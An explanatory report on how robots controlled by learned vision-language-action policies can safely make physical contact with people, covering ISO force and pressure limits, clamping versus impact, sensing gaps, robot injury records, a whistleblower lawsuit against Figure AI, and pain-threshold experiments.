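# Safe physical contact for learned robot policies with little touch sensing

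## What happens when a robot without touch sensing meets a person

Contact safety in robotics means keeping a robot's touch from hurting people. Factories long relied on fences to keep people away from robots. In the 1990s engineers began to develop collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people and so can't be fenced off from them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that lists limits on the force and pressure a robot may put on each region of the body. Engineers call allowing contact within those limits power and force limiting. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots in workplaces, adopted the limits unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). That edition also uses "collaborative" only for a whole application, meaning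 the arm together with its tool and task, and no longer for a robot by itself.

Engineers train the controllers for many newer robots from data instead of programming them by hand. These controllers take in camera images and the robot's joint angles, but usually no information about where the robot is touching something or how hard.

A robot arm is reaching across a table for a cup when a person's forearm comes between the gripper and the cup. The gripper strikes the forearm, pushes it down onto the tabletop, and keeps pushing towards the cup.

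### The impact and the pressing

The collision begins with transient contact, a brief impact that the standards count as the first half second. Quasi-static contact follows, in which the robot keeps pressing the forearm against the table. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in the transient phase as in the quasi-static one, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

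The two phases also differ in how much a controller can help. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, explains that the impact is too fast for the control system to reduce its force. Only choices made beforehand help: a slower approach, a lighter arm, a soft cover, some give in the drive. The pressing phase is slower, so a quick controller can still stop or back away. The paper attributes most real injuries, and especially the fatal ones, to this later phase, in which the machine continues to do work on the body. For the forearm on the table, a controller could therefore cut short the more dangerous part of the accident, provided it first detects that something is wrong.

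Whether the forearm can move away matters as much as how long the contact lasts. If the gripper had struck it in mid-air, the person's arm would have swung aside, which is called free contact. Here the table behind the forearm stops it from moving, so the contact is constrained. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite experiments with edged impactors in which critical skin injuries appeared only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was constrained.

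ISO/TS 15066 conflates how long a contact lasts with whether the body part can recoil. It describes quasi-static contact as long and clamped, and transient contact as short and free. A robot that taps a hand lying on a table and withdraws at once fits neither description. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues show that an assessor can defend several readings of this case, which lead to different permitted speeds for the same robot. They propose deciding separately, first whether the body part can recoil and then how long the force lasts. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a robot that descends towards a table and may clamp the operator's hand. In a constrained impact, the force dies away after the first peak if the hand is not clamped, but persists if it is.

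### Why force and pressure are different hazards

Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N), and pressure is that force divided by the contact area. Suppose a robot's gripper presses on a person's forearm with 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. If a flat robot palm makes contact over 50 square centimetres, the pressure is 1 N per square centimetre. If the robot is instead holding a tool whose edge touches the skin along a strip 20 mm long and 0.5 mm wide, the contact area is 0.1 square centimetres and the same force produces 500 N per square centimetre. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would give the same reading in both cases.

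This is why the standards list both quantities, and why a robot can meet the force limit and still cut someone. Kirschner and colleagues note that a sharp object striking a clamped body part may only graze the skin if the contact is short, but will probably cut or stab if the object keeps pressing. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and treats sharp contact as something to avoid altogether. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) call for additional criteria where clamping, sharp edges or tools are involved. An engineer can file down the edges of the one tool a factory robot carries, but a robot that clears a kitchen table picks up whatever is there, including forks.

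### What a learned policy receives and what it outputs

A learned policy is a controller, trained from demonstrations or by trial and error, that maps observations to robot motion. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the kind that has drawn the most attention. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further to output robot motion. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

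Kadam and Parsa write the policy as a rule that produces a list of future actions,

A = [a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1)],

from three inputs at time t: the camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the cup", and the robot's reading of its own body. That last input sounds as if it might include effort, but it normally does not. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes it as the robot's kinematic configuration, for example the position and orientation of the arm's end and the state of the gripper. Some research models do add joint torques or wrist forces. They are the exceptions, and *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls the standard kind "force-blind".

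Camera images can't reliably make up for missing touch sensing. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, observed that during fine contact the scene looks almost static and the gripper or the part hides the point that matters. In failed attempts to put a key in a lock, their robot missed the hard stop and kept pushing past it. People who watch a robot instead of feeling what it touches have the same trouble. In *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation*, van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026) had 17 volunteers steer two robot arms that squeezed and lifted a box. The volunteers could not directly see the difference between touching the box and clamping it, and they finished the lifting tasks 24% faster when a headset displayed a line that lengthened as the arms pushed harder. A forearm pressed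 with 5 N of force probably also looks much like one pressed with 50 N.

The list A is an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the policy outputs at once and the robot carries out before the next decision. Chunks are used because large models are slow. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, give a time of 50 to 300 milliseconds for one pass through a VLA, while the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A chunk that covers half a second to two seconds supplies those targets while the model computes, but it makes the robot slower to react. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, report that robots often carry out about half of each chunk before switching to a new one.

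Suppose the robot executes 25 of the 50 targets in a one-second chunk. If the gripper hits the forearm just after the chunk begins, half a second passes before any image of the collision can change the motion. By then the transient phase is over and the forearm is in the pressing phase, and the new images may not show that anything is wrong.

### The sensors a robot usually has

Nearly all of these robots have cameras and joint encoders, which measure joint angles, but force sensing varies more from robot to robot. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the main types: a six-axis force/torque sensor at the wrist, which measures the total force and torque passing through it; a joint torque sensor, which measures the twisting load at one joint; and motor current, which roughly indicates how hard a motor is working. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) lists many common robots that have neither joint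 torque sensors nor a force/torque sensor at the end of the arm, including the ALOHA and ViperX arms and the Unitree G1 humanoid. A computer can still read the motor current on all of them.

Tactile sensing, the measurement of pressure at the robot's own surface, is even rarer. Zhang and Deng found that most robot hands with tactile sensing have it only at the fingertips. If the side of a finger or the back of the hand hits the person's forearm, fingertip sensors don't detect the contact.

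| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss when the robot hits a forearm | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images of the scene | The force, and whatever the gripper hides | Nearly all robots with learned policies |
| Joint encoder | Joint angles | The force, except as a gap between the commanded and the actual angle | Nearly all |
| Motor current | Approximate motor effort | Light contact, which gearbox friction can mask | Most modern motors, though policies seldom receive it |
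| Joint torque sensor | Load at one joint | The exact place of contact | Some arms, such as the Franka and the KUKA iiwa |
| Wrist force/torque sensor | Total force and torque through the wrist | Contact on the robot's elbow or upper arm, and how concentrated the force is | Often an expensive add-on |
| Fingertip tactile sensor | Pressure at the fingertip pads | Contact anywhere else | A minority of hands |

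Software can infer some contacts from motor current or from the gap between commanded and actual motion. But a robot may well have a useful signal in its motors that never reaches the policy.

### How an error in the target becomes a push

Zhang and Deng explain that nearly all learned policies output positions, either the joint angles the arm should take or the place its end should reach. A separate controller, the servo, turns each position into motor torque. It compares the actual position with the target up to a thousand times a second and raises the torque as the gap between them widens. This method, called position control, works well in free air because the arm follows closely and the gap stays small. When an obstacle blocks the arm, the gap cannot close, and the torque grows with the gap until something yields or a safety limit trips.

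This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the policy. The target at the cup was sensible, but the forearm was in the way, so the servo pushed against it exactly as it would push against friction in a stiff joint. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that engineers cannot judge the safety of contact from positions alone.

Impedance control makes the relation between gap and push explicit, and usually gentler. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper joined it to the target. Van den Brandt and colleagues compare it to a rubber band: move the target away and the band pulls the arm after it, block the arm and the pull becomes a force on the obstacle. Once the arm has stopped moving, the damper adds nothing and the force is

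F = K × d,

where K is the stiffness of the virtual spring and d the distance between the arm and its target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target 5 cm inside the forearm, the robot presses with 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 N. Van den Brandt and colleagues chose 200 N/m for their own arms to prevent excessive contact forces, which would give 10 N in the same position. They mention another research system that used 600 N/m, or 30 N.

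The formula describes the force of steady pressing. The peak force of the initial impact depends largely on the arm's speed and moving mass, so a soft spring setting does not make a fast arm safe. The spring setting also doesn't cap the force. If the policy moves the target to 20 cm beyond the point of contact, the same 1,000 N/m spring pushes with 200 N unless a separate limit stops it.

Softness also has practical drawbacks. A soft arm lags behind its target and follows it less exactly. Impedance control also needs motors that can deliver a commanded torque, and Zhang and Deng note that conventional industrial arms cannot, because of friction and inertia in their gearboxes. On those arms engineers can use admittance control instead, but it needs a wrist sensor to measure the contact force. The controller then shifts the position target so that the arm gives way. With either method, the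 stiffness can be set for each task. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) describes policies that output the stiffness, but Zhang and Deng count only a few. Most policies output a position and leave the contact force to the settings of the underlying controller.

### Limits written for a known path

To apply the contact limits, an engineer works out where the arm could hit or trap someone in a given application, which body part would be involved, whether that part could recoil and what shape would touch it, then lowers the speed until the expected or measured force is acceptable. This is laborious but possible for an arm that repeats one programmed path all day. Vorndamme and colleagues add that current laws and standards exclude unforeseen events by treating them as invalid operation. Many of the stricter mathematical safety methods depend on a similar assumption. Thumm and colleagues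 object that some approaches require a trajectory fixed beforehand and chosen so that it cannot clamp anyone, which autonomous robots do not have.

A learned policy computes its path from the latest images as it moves. If someone moves the cup 10 cm or leans into the camera's view, the next action chunk may send the arm a different way. The limits for the forearm still apply because they depend on the human body. But the engineer no longer has a list of places to check them, and cannot predict how fast the gripper will be moving when it touches the forearm or what it will be holding.

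## What recorded robot injuries show about the hazards

A risk assessor who can't list in advance where a robot will touch people can still look at how robots have hurt people. Three sets of US records are detailed enough to be useful: a census of workplace deaths, employers' reports of severe injuries, and workers' compensation claims. Most of the robots in these records were traditional factory machines. The records don't include the type of controller, so nobody can use them to count the injuries that learned policies have caused.

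### How robots have killed people

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile robots for 7. Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports and similar documents. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the matches to check that a robot played a part.

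The codes classify 25 of the 41 deaths as caught in or compressed by running machinery and only 5 as struck by something. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for robots "striking" the victim, 78% of cases, because it counts every death in which a robot moving under its own power touched the person, including crushing deaths.

Accounts of single deaths are just as imprecise. In 1984 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated the death of a worker who had entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting off the power. Layne writes that the robot's arm struck the worker. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) summarizes the same case on its *Robotics* page, but instead describes a constrained contact in which the worker was pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole.

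Being trapped or crushed is the most common recorded cause of death, but "caught in running machinery" can also include people trapped in a machine that the robot serves, such as a moulding press. The published codes don't separate these deaths from those in which the robot itself pressed someone against something.

The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths. The task is given in 17 of these, and in 12 of these 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher, because the census gave its writers less space before 2011 and they may have left it out. Maintenance appears in 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with 8 of the 19 before. Layne adds that OSHA cites similar findings from Japan and Sweden, where many injuries happened during repair, testing, setup and programming.

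Three of the investigated cases show how such deaths happen. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. In the third, an accidentally tripped light sensor started a robotic platform, which hit the operator. All three machines still had power. Factories guard against this with lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and locks the switch before reaching in.

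### Severe injuries and everyday ones

Employers under federal OSHA must report any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, according to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report*. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

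That is about ten accidents a year. Employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports from all causes in 2024, according to *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) from the industrial hygiene association AIHA. Robots therefore account for roughly one report in a thousand. Federal OSHA covers only about half of US workers, so the true number of robot accidents is certainly higher.

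Less serious injuries show up in insurance claims. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the files of the state fund that insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers and found 2,399 possible claims by keyword. Three reviewers read each description and accepted 1,076 claims as robot-related. In 85% of the accepted claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work.

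Open wounds and bruises made up 632 of the 1,516 diagnoses. Another 38 were crushing injuries, and 34 were intracranial injuries, the group that includes concussion. Of the 65 fractures with a recorded location, 44 were in the arm, hand or shoulder. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

The causes look quite different from those in the death census:

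| Cause | US deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in or compressed by equipment | 25 (61%) | 144 (13%) |
| Struck by an object or equipment | 5 (12%) | 301 (28%) |
| Person struck against an object or equipment | 0 | 165 (15%) |
| Transport incident | 6 (15%) | 11 (1%) |
| Everything else, including falls and overexertion | 5 (12%) | 455 (42%) |
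| Total | 41 | 1,076 |

Among injuries from contact with equipment, people being caught or compressed account for 25 of 30 deaths but 144 of 623 claims. Clamping is therefore less common than blows but far more likely to kill, which fits the greater danger of the pressing phase.

The Ohio categories are rough, though. A machine-learning program assigned them from descriptions of one to three sentences. "Struck by" includes a blow from any object, such as a part the robot dropped, and in 202 of the claims the robot had no power. The 301 cases are therefore not a reliable count of collisions with a robot arm.

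### Caged robots, collaborative arms and mobile robots

The records often don't show whether a robot was behind a fence or shared space with people. Suresh and colleagues could identify 150 of their claims as involving caged robots and 336 as involving uncaged ones. For the other 590, more than half, the description didn't include enough information to tell. In the death census, about a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, but writers may have left these out of other descriptions for lack of room.

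Injuries from collaborative arms are even harder to assess, because the Ohio study gives no usable count for arms that run under power and force limiting. It classes 815 claims, or 76%, as "collaborative", but the label describes the application rather than the design of the arm. Reviewers assigned it to work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and welders filed more of the claims than any other occupation. The study period also begins 15 years before ISO/TS 15066 came out. Many of the machines in this group were therefore probably conventional robots with a worker close by.

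Mobile robots are easier to identify in the records, and they injure people differently. They account for 7 of the deaths, 23 of the severe accidents and 64 of the Ohio claims. In one Ohio case, an employee reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over their hand. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Washington State published safety recommendations that year after a laser-guided forklift and a demolition robot were involved in separate accidents, one of them fatal. Learned policies increasingly control arms mounted on wheeled or legged bases, so an assessor has to consider injuries from both the arm and the base.

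### The lawsuit over Figure AI's humanoids

The three datasets end between 2017 and 2022, too early to include current humanoids. One public account of how hard such a robot can hit comes from a lawsuit, and no court has tested it yet.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could Crush Human Skull*, Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot, which moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts measured at twenty times the threshold of pain. He also estimated that its force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull. The suit also alleges that a malfunctioning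 robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

The complaint also alleges that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, lists a further allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Gruendel says the company dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed warnings, and cited a "change in direction".

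Figure denies these claims. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. As of early December 2026, none of the claims had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

These press and legal summaries omit the test forces in newtons, the body part that the threshold applied to, and whether the target could recoil. They also don't identify the controller, so it is unknown whether a learned policy was in control during the tests or the near miss. Figure's robots run Helix, a vision-language-action model, but a scripted motion or a motor controller fault could also swing an arm into a refrigerator.

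The case may never establish how hard the robot hits. Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful dismissal under California law, and one of the statutes protects an employee who reasonably believed he was disclosing a violation, so a court could rule for either side without resolving that question.

### What the records leave out

Anyone who counts robot injuries must first decide what a robot is. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes investigators in Washington State searching for keywords, as Layne did, because no standard classification exists. The count depends heavily on the method. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, while Layne later counted 41 over a period two years longer. Layne thinks the keyword search missed some cases. At the time of that paper, the Bureau of Labor Statistics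 was considering separate codes for robots.

None of the sources records how many hours people spend within a robot's reach, which is a bigger problem for a risk assessor. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable employee counts from which to calculate a rate. A change in how many people worked near robots could also explain part of the fall. Layne's counts of deaths have the same limitation. Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each of the five periods while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot therefore seems to have fallen, but the risk per hour of working beside one is unknown.

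Injury counts also leave out the harm that robots prevent. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots was associated with a 5% decline in disability, because robots took over some of the physically demanding work. They also cite research from developing countries where injury rates rose in the first years after industries adopted robots, then fell once safety regulation caught up. The second finding is a reason for care when introducing a new type of machine.

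The records omit most minor contact. A bruise falls far below OSHA's threshold for a severe injury, and it enters the Ohio files only if the worker files a claim. Some workers don't file because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. The Ohio data also excludes most very large employers, which insure themselves. All three systems cover only work injuries, so they omit residents hurt by robots at home.

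This gap is a problem for robots under power and force limiting, because the records don't capture the light contact they are allowed to make. A robot with no reported injuries may never touch anyone, or it may bruise someone every week. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the robot's model number with each injury. With a learned policy, an investigator would also need the software version and a log of the robot's motion, because an update can change how the same machine behaves.

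### The hazards to design for

On this evidence, clamping is the main hazard. In the death census, five times as many people were caught or compressed as were struck. Clamping can also happen outside factories, where a kitchen counter or a wall can take the place of the steel safety pole. An assessor therefore has to examine the robot's surroundings as well as the robot, and with a learned policy has to assume that the arm may approach any nearby surface.

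A robot that starts moving again while someone is reaching into it is nearly as serious a hazard. For industrial robots, Layne recommends guarding, full power shutdown and lockout. At home the owner will clear the jam, probably without cutting the power, and current robots get stuck often. Modern Robotics recounts Figure's September 2026 report that its Helix 2.5 policy completed 237 of 420 household trials in homes where it had not trained. If a person steps in during each of the other 183 to free a bag or take away a plate, the situation resembles the one in which many of the factory workers died, though usually with a much weaker machine. A stationary robot may also just be waiting for its next action chunk.

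The robot must also be able to let go of a person. In the first recorded US robot death, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts hit a worker at a car plant and kept working. Nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. A person alone with a household robot might wait longer for help.

Blows are less deadly in these records but more common. The severe ones include head fractures, and a humanoid's hands can easily reach a person's head. Fingers need attention because amputations are so common among the severe injuries from stationary robots. Fingers can get caught in the gripper or in the gaps at the robot's joints. A mobile base also puts legs and feet at risk.

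## Choosing force and pressure limits for the human body

To design against clamping and blows, an engineer needs to know how much force a hand, a chest or a face can take. Most engineers take the figures from ISO/TS 15066 or from Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, which repeats them. ISO classes the annex as informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. The figures rest on a mixture of measurements and estimates, and newer experiments suggest that several are too high.

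### Where the figures came from

ISO/TS 15066 goes back to a 2009 recommendation by the IFA, the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The IFA searched medical literature and databases for injuries caused by external forces, and from these it proposed limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure on each part of a simple body model.

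DGUV then worked with the University of Mainz to measure pain directly. Researchers slowly pressed a plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the person reported pain. The load at that moment is the pain-onset threshold. The plunger was an aluminium block with a face 14 mm square and slightly rounded edges, a shape researchers in this field call semi-sharp. This shape concentrates force more than a padded robot arm would, but far less than a knife.

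Only the pressure limits come from the Mainz measurements, according to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The force limits for blunt contact are estimates from the literature, and Behrens and colleagues describe them as preliminary. ISO also noted in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), that the values "are expected to evolve in future editions".

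The Mainz tests pressed slowly on volunteers and did not include impacts. The limits for transient contact are the slow-pressing limits multiplied by at least two, a step that Zanella and colleagues consider consistent with the experimental evidence.

Researchers also disagree about what the limits represent. Behrens and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any load beyond the onset of pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, describe the standard's impact limits as related to the onset of injury. DGUV bases the permitted load on either the pain threshold or the first swelling or minor bruise, depending on the risk of a collision. The "ISO pain limit" that an engineer quotes for a blunt impact may therefore be an estimate of when bruising starts.

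### Most people feel pain at the limit

The ISO pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. Three-quarters of the volunteers had thresholds at or below the limit, so they would feel some pain when the robot reached it.

Behrens and colleagues kept the same percentile for their own proposed limits, and they published the curves behind them, so anyone can work out a stricter value. The load at which a share q of a group feels pain is

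y(q) = exp(β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q / (1 − q))),

where x is the share of men in the group, β₀ sets the general level, β₁ the difference between women and men, and α the spread between individuals. For slow, blunt pressing on the back of the hand, β₀ is 4.67, β₁ is zero and α is 0.28. With q = 0.75 the formula gives 145 N. With q = 0.05, which would spare 95% of people any pain, it gives 47 N, about a third as much.

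The share of men in the workforce matters a lot at some points on the body. Behrens and colleagues assumed a workforce that is 70% male. For slow, blunt pressing on the breastbone, the 75th percentile is about 80 N for that workforce, 51 N for women alone and 97 N for men alone. They found no significant difference between women and men on the fingers.

### Newer measurements

To replace the estimates with measurements, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 body locations, using two machines. One was a hand-cranked plunger that pushed into the skin at 1 mm per second until the volunteer first felt slight pain and released it with a handheld switch. The other was a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg, which struck the same spot a little faster each time, up to 1.25 m/s. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part still. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds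 so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

The table shows the results for four body regions beside the energy limits in ISO 10218-2, as Thumm and colleagues quote them. Contact energy is the kinetic energy available to deform tissue in a collision. The blunt contact was a foam disc 30 mm across, and the semi-sharp one was the same block the Mainz researchers used.

| Body region (point tested) | ISO energy limit, blunt contact | Slow pressing, blunt | Impact, blunt | Slow pressing, semi-sharp |
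|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand (back of the hand) | 0.49 J | 150 N | 250 N | 170 N/cm² |
| Forearm (muscle) | 1.3 J | 100 N | 170 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 1.6 J | 80 N | 110 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Face (jaw muscle) | 0.11 J | 40 N | 70 N | 40 N/cm² |

The last three columns give the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose, not ISO values. Engineers should take ISO's own force and pressure limits from the standard itself, because trade websites list conflicting values.

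The face is one region where the ISO/TS 15066 limits can be compared directly with the newer measurements. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* quotes these limits as 65 N and 110 N/cm². The force limit falls within the newer 95% confidence interval for the jaw muscle, which is 23 to 77 N. The pressure limit is nearly twice the upper end of the corresponding interval, which is 23 to 62 N/cm².

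However, that pressure result comes from only 11 people. Behrens and colleagues divided their volunteers into five groups and based each figure on one or two of those groups. Most limits for blunt contact with the arms and legs come from about 40 people, and those for the head come from about 20. All the limits for slow semi-sharp pressing come from the same 11 people as the pressure result.

The pendulum experiments also tested the doubling rule. On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in slow pressing, and 2.8 times as much pressure in a semi-sharp impact. Doubling is therefore a fair average, but it is inaccurate at some points on the body. On the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder, the threshold rose only from 97 N in slow pressing to 115 N in an impact, whereas the doubling rule would permit 194 N.

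Han and colleagues got higher values for the same muscle, the deltoid. They swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, and raised the speed until each man reported pain. At the 75th percentile, the deltoid threshold was about 168 N for a wedge with a rounded edge and 272 N for a broad cylinder. The thigh thresholds were 255 N for the wedge and 311 N for the cylinder. ISO/TS 15066 allows impacts of 300 N to the upper arm and 440 N to the thigh, more than either study found.

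Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Han and colleagues tested only young men and left the arm free to swing back, while Behrens and colleagues strapped the arm down and used a small disc as the contact surface. The strapped-down figures are probably the better guide for a robot that may trap someone against a table. The wedge and cylinder were tested on the same muscle in the same men, so shape alone changed the tolerable force by about 100 N. A single force limit per body region therefore can't suit every gripper.

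### Sharp edges

ISO/TS 15066 does not cover sharp contact, so for years engineers had no comparable figures for tools, broken plastic or sheet metal. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have been collecting them in tests on pig feet, whose skin and small outer toes (dew claws) resemble human hands and fingers.

The first experiments imitated a clamped finger. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) reports 351 impacts on dew claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks, made by dropping weights with edged and pointed tips. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and Elshani then used two pendulums, one for the robot and one for the arm, so that the struck hand could recoil.

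Thumm and colleagues turned both sets of results into energy limits for their own robot controller:

| Shape | Clamped | Free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

The ISO limit for blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 J, about 25 times the limit of roughly 0.02 J for a clamped edge. This ratio understates the difference, because the blunt limit concerns pain and the edge limit concerns broken skin. A 4 kg mass moving at 10 cm per second has 0.02 J of kinetic energy. A robot could cut a trapped finger while staying within the ISO energy limit for the hand.

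People rarely meet an edge squarely, so Kirschner, Huber and colleagues studied glancing blows in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026). They ran 1,080 impacts at 1 to 2 m/s with the edge, the wedge and the sheet, and counted 107 skin cuts and 7 tendon injuries. Injuries were less likely at 45 degrees (11%) than at 70 degrees (19%), which is closer to a square hit. With the edge, they saw no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J, about twice the limit for a square hit on a hand that can recoil. A limit chosen for square hits should therefore cover glancing ones too, at least for hands and arms.

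These energy limits are a starting point and shouldn't yet be treated as safe values for people. Kirschner and colleagues expect human thresholds to be equal to or lower than the pig thresholds. The edge still cut skin at the gentlest settings they tried, so they call for further tests at lower energies. They also set each limit in the database at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused injury, so some injuries occurred below the limit. Thumm and colleagues apply the clamped values to every part of the body, assuming that human skin everywhere behaves like a dew claw. An edge of a different sharpness would need its own tests, because damage depends on how concentrated the energy is.

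### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers to find out where injury begins. The closest thing they can measure on living people is pain, which seems to start well before harm in blunt contact. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts. If tissue behaves like a simple spring, the stored energy grows with the square of the force, so bruising or swelling takes about nine times the energy. The Korean results also suggest that pain comes before injury. Han and colleagues struck 37 men until they felt pain, under four conditions each, and found reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

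Industry's main complaint is that this margin is too generous. Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow and ask whether the lost productivity is justified. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for a higher threshold in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*. They pressed on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men and recorded both the first pain and the most pain each man could bear. Kirschner and colleagues mention another possibility, tolerating superficial cuts if they are unlikely enough.

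But pain thresholds vary considerably. For slow, blunt pressing on the forehead, Behrens and colleagues found an average threshold of 77 N, with a standard deviation of 58 N. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, note that pain depends on the contact surface, the body region and whether it arises in the skin or deeper tissue. Thresholds also vary over short distances, so Behrens and colleagues consider their limits valid only for the exact points they tested.

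A more serious problem for clamping is that the volunteers released the plunger themselves the moment it hurt. Someone whose arm a robot has pinned to a table can't do that, and none of these studies shows what happens when a load at the limit stays on for ten minutes. A force limit for clamping should therefore come with a time limit or a way for the person to get free.

On balance, pain onset is a sensible and fairly cautious limit for brief, blunt contact with a healthy adult. It shouldn't be used for edges, because pain thresholds measured with blunt contact can't be used to predict when an edge will break the skin.

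### People and contacts the limits leave out

ISO 10218-2:2025 applies to workplaces where the public is kept out and the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products in the home, service robots that the public can reach, medical robots and robots that care for people, so it does not cover a household humanoid or an arm that feeds a patient.

The experiments have a similar bias. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age, from 16 to 67, with no health condition that could complicate the tests. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure and disorders of the nerves, muscles or bones. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. None of these studies included children or people in their eighties.

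Pain limits protect people only if injury takes much more force or pressure than pain does, and researchers measured that gap in healthy adults. Frail people have a lower pain threshold, and thin skin or brittle bone probably also narrows the gap. A person with nerve damage may feel no pain before an injury, and so wouldn't pull away or call out.

Engineers use the limits for such people anyway, because they have little else. The study in sheltered workshops, which employ people with disabilities, set up a KUKA arm beside its participants. Its safety calculation capped the joint torque at 25 newton-metres, which gives a force of about 31 N at a reach of 0.8 m. Over the assumed contact area of 4 cm², the pressure is about 8 N/cm², far below the ISO limit for the face. This is reassuring because the margin is large, and a robot running close to the limit beside the same people would be much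 harder to defend.

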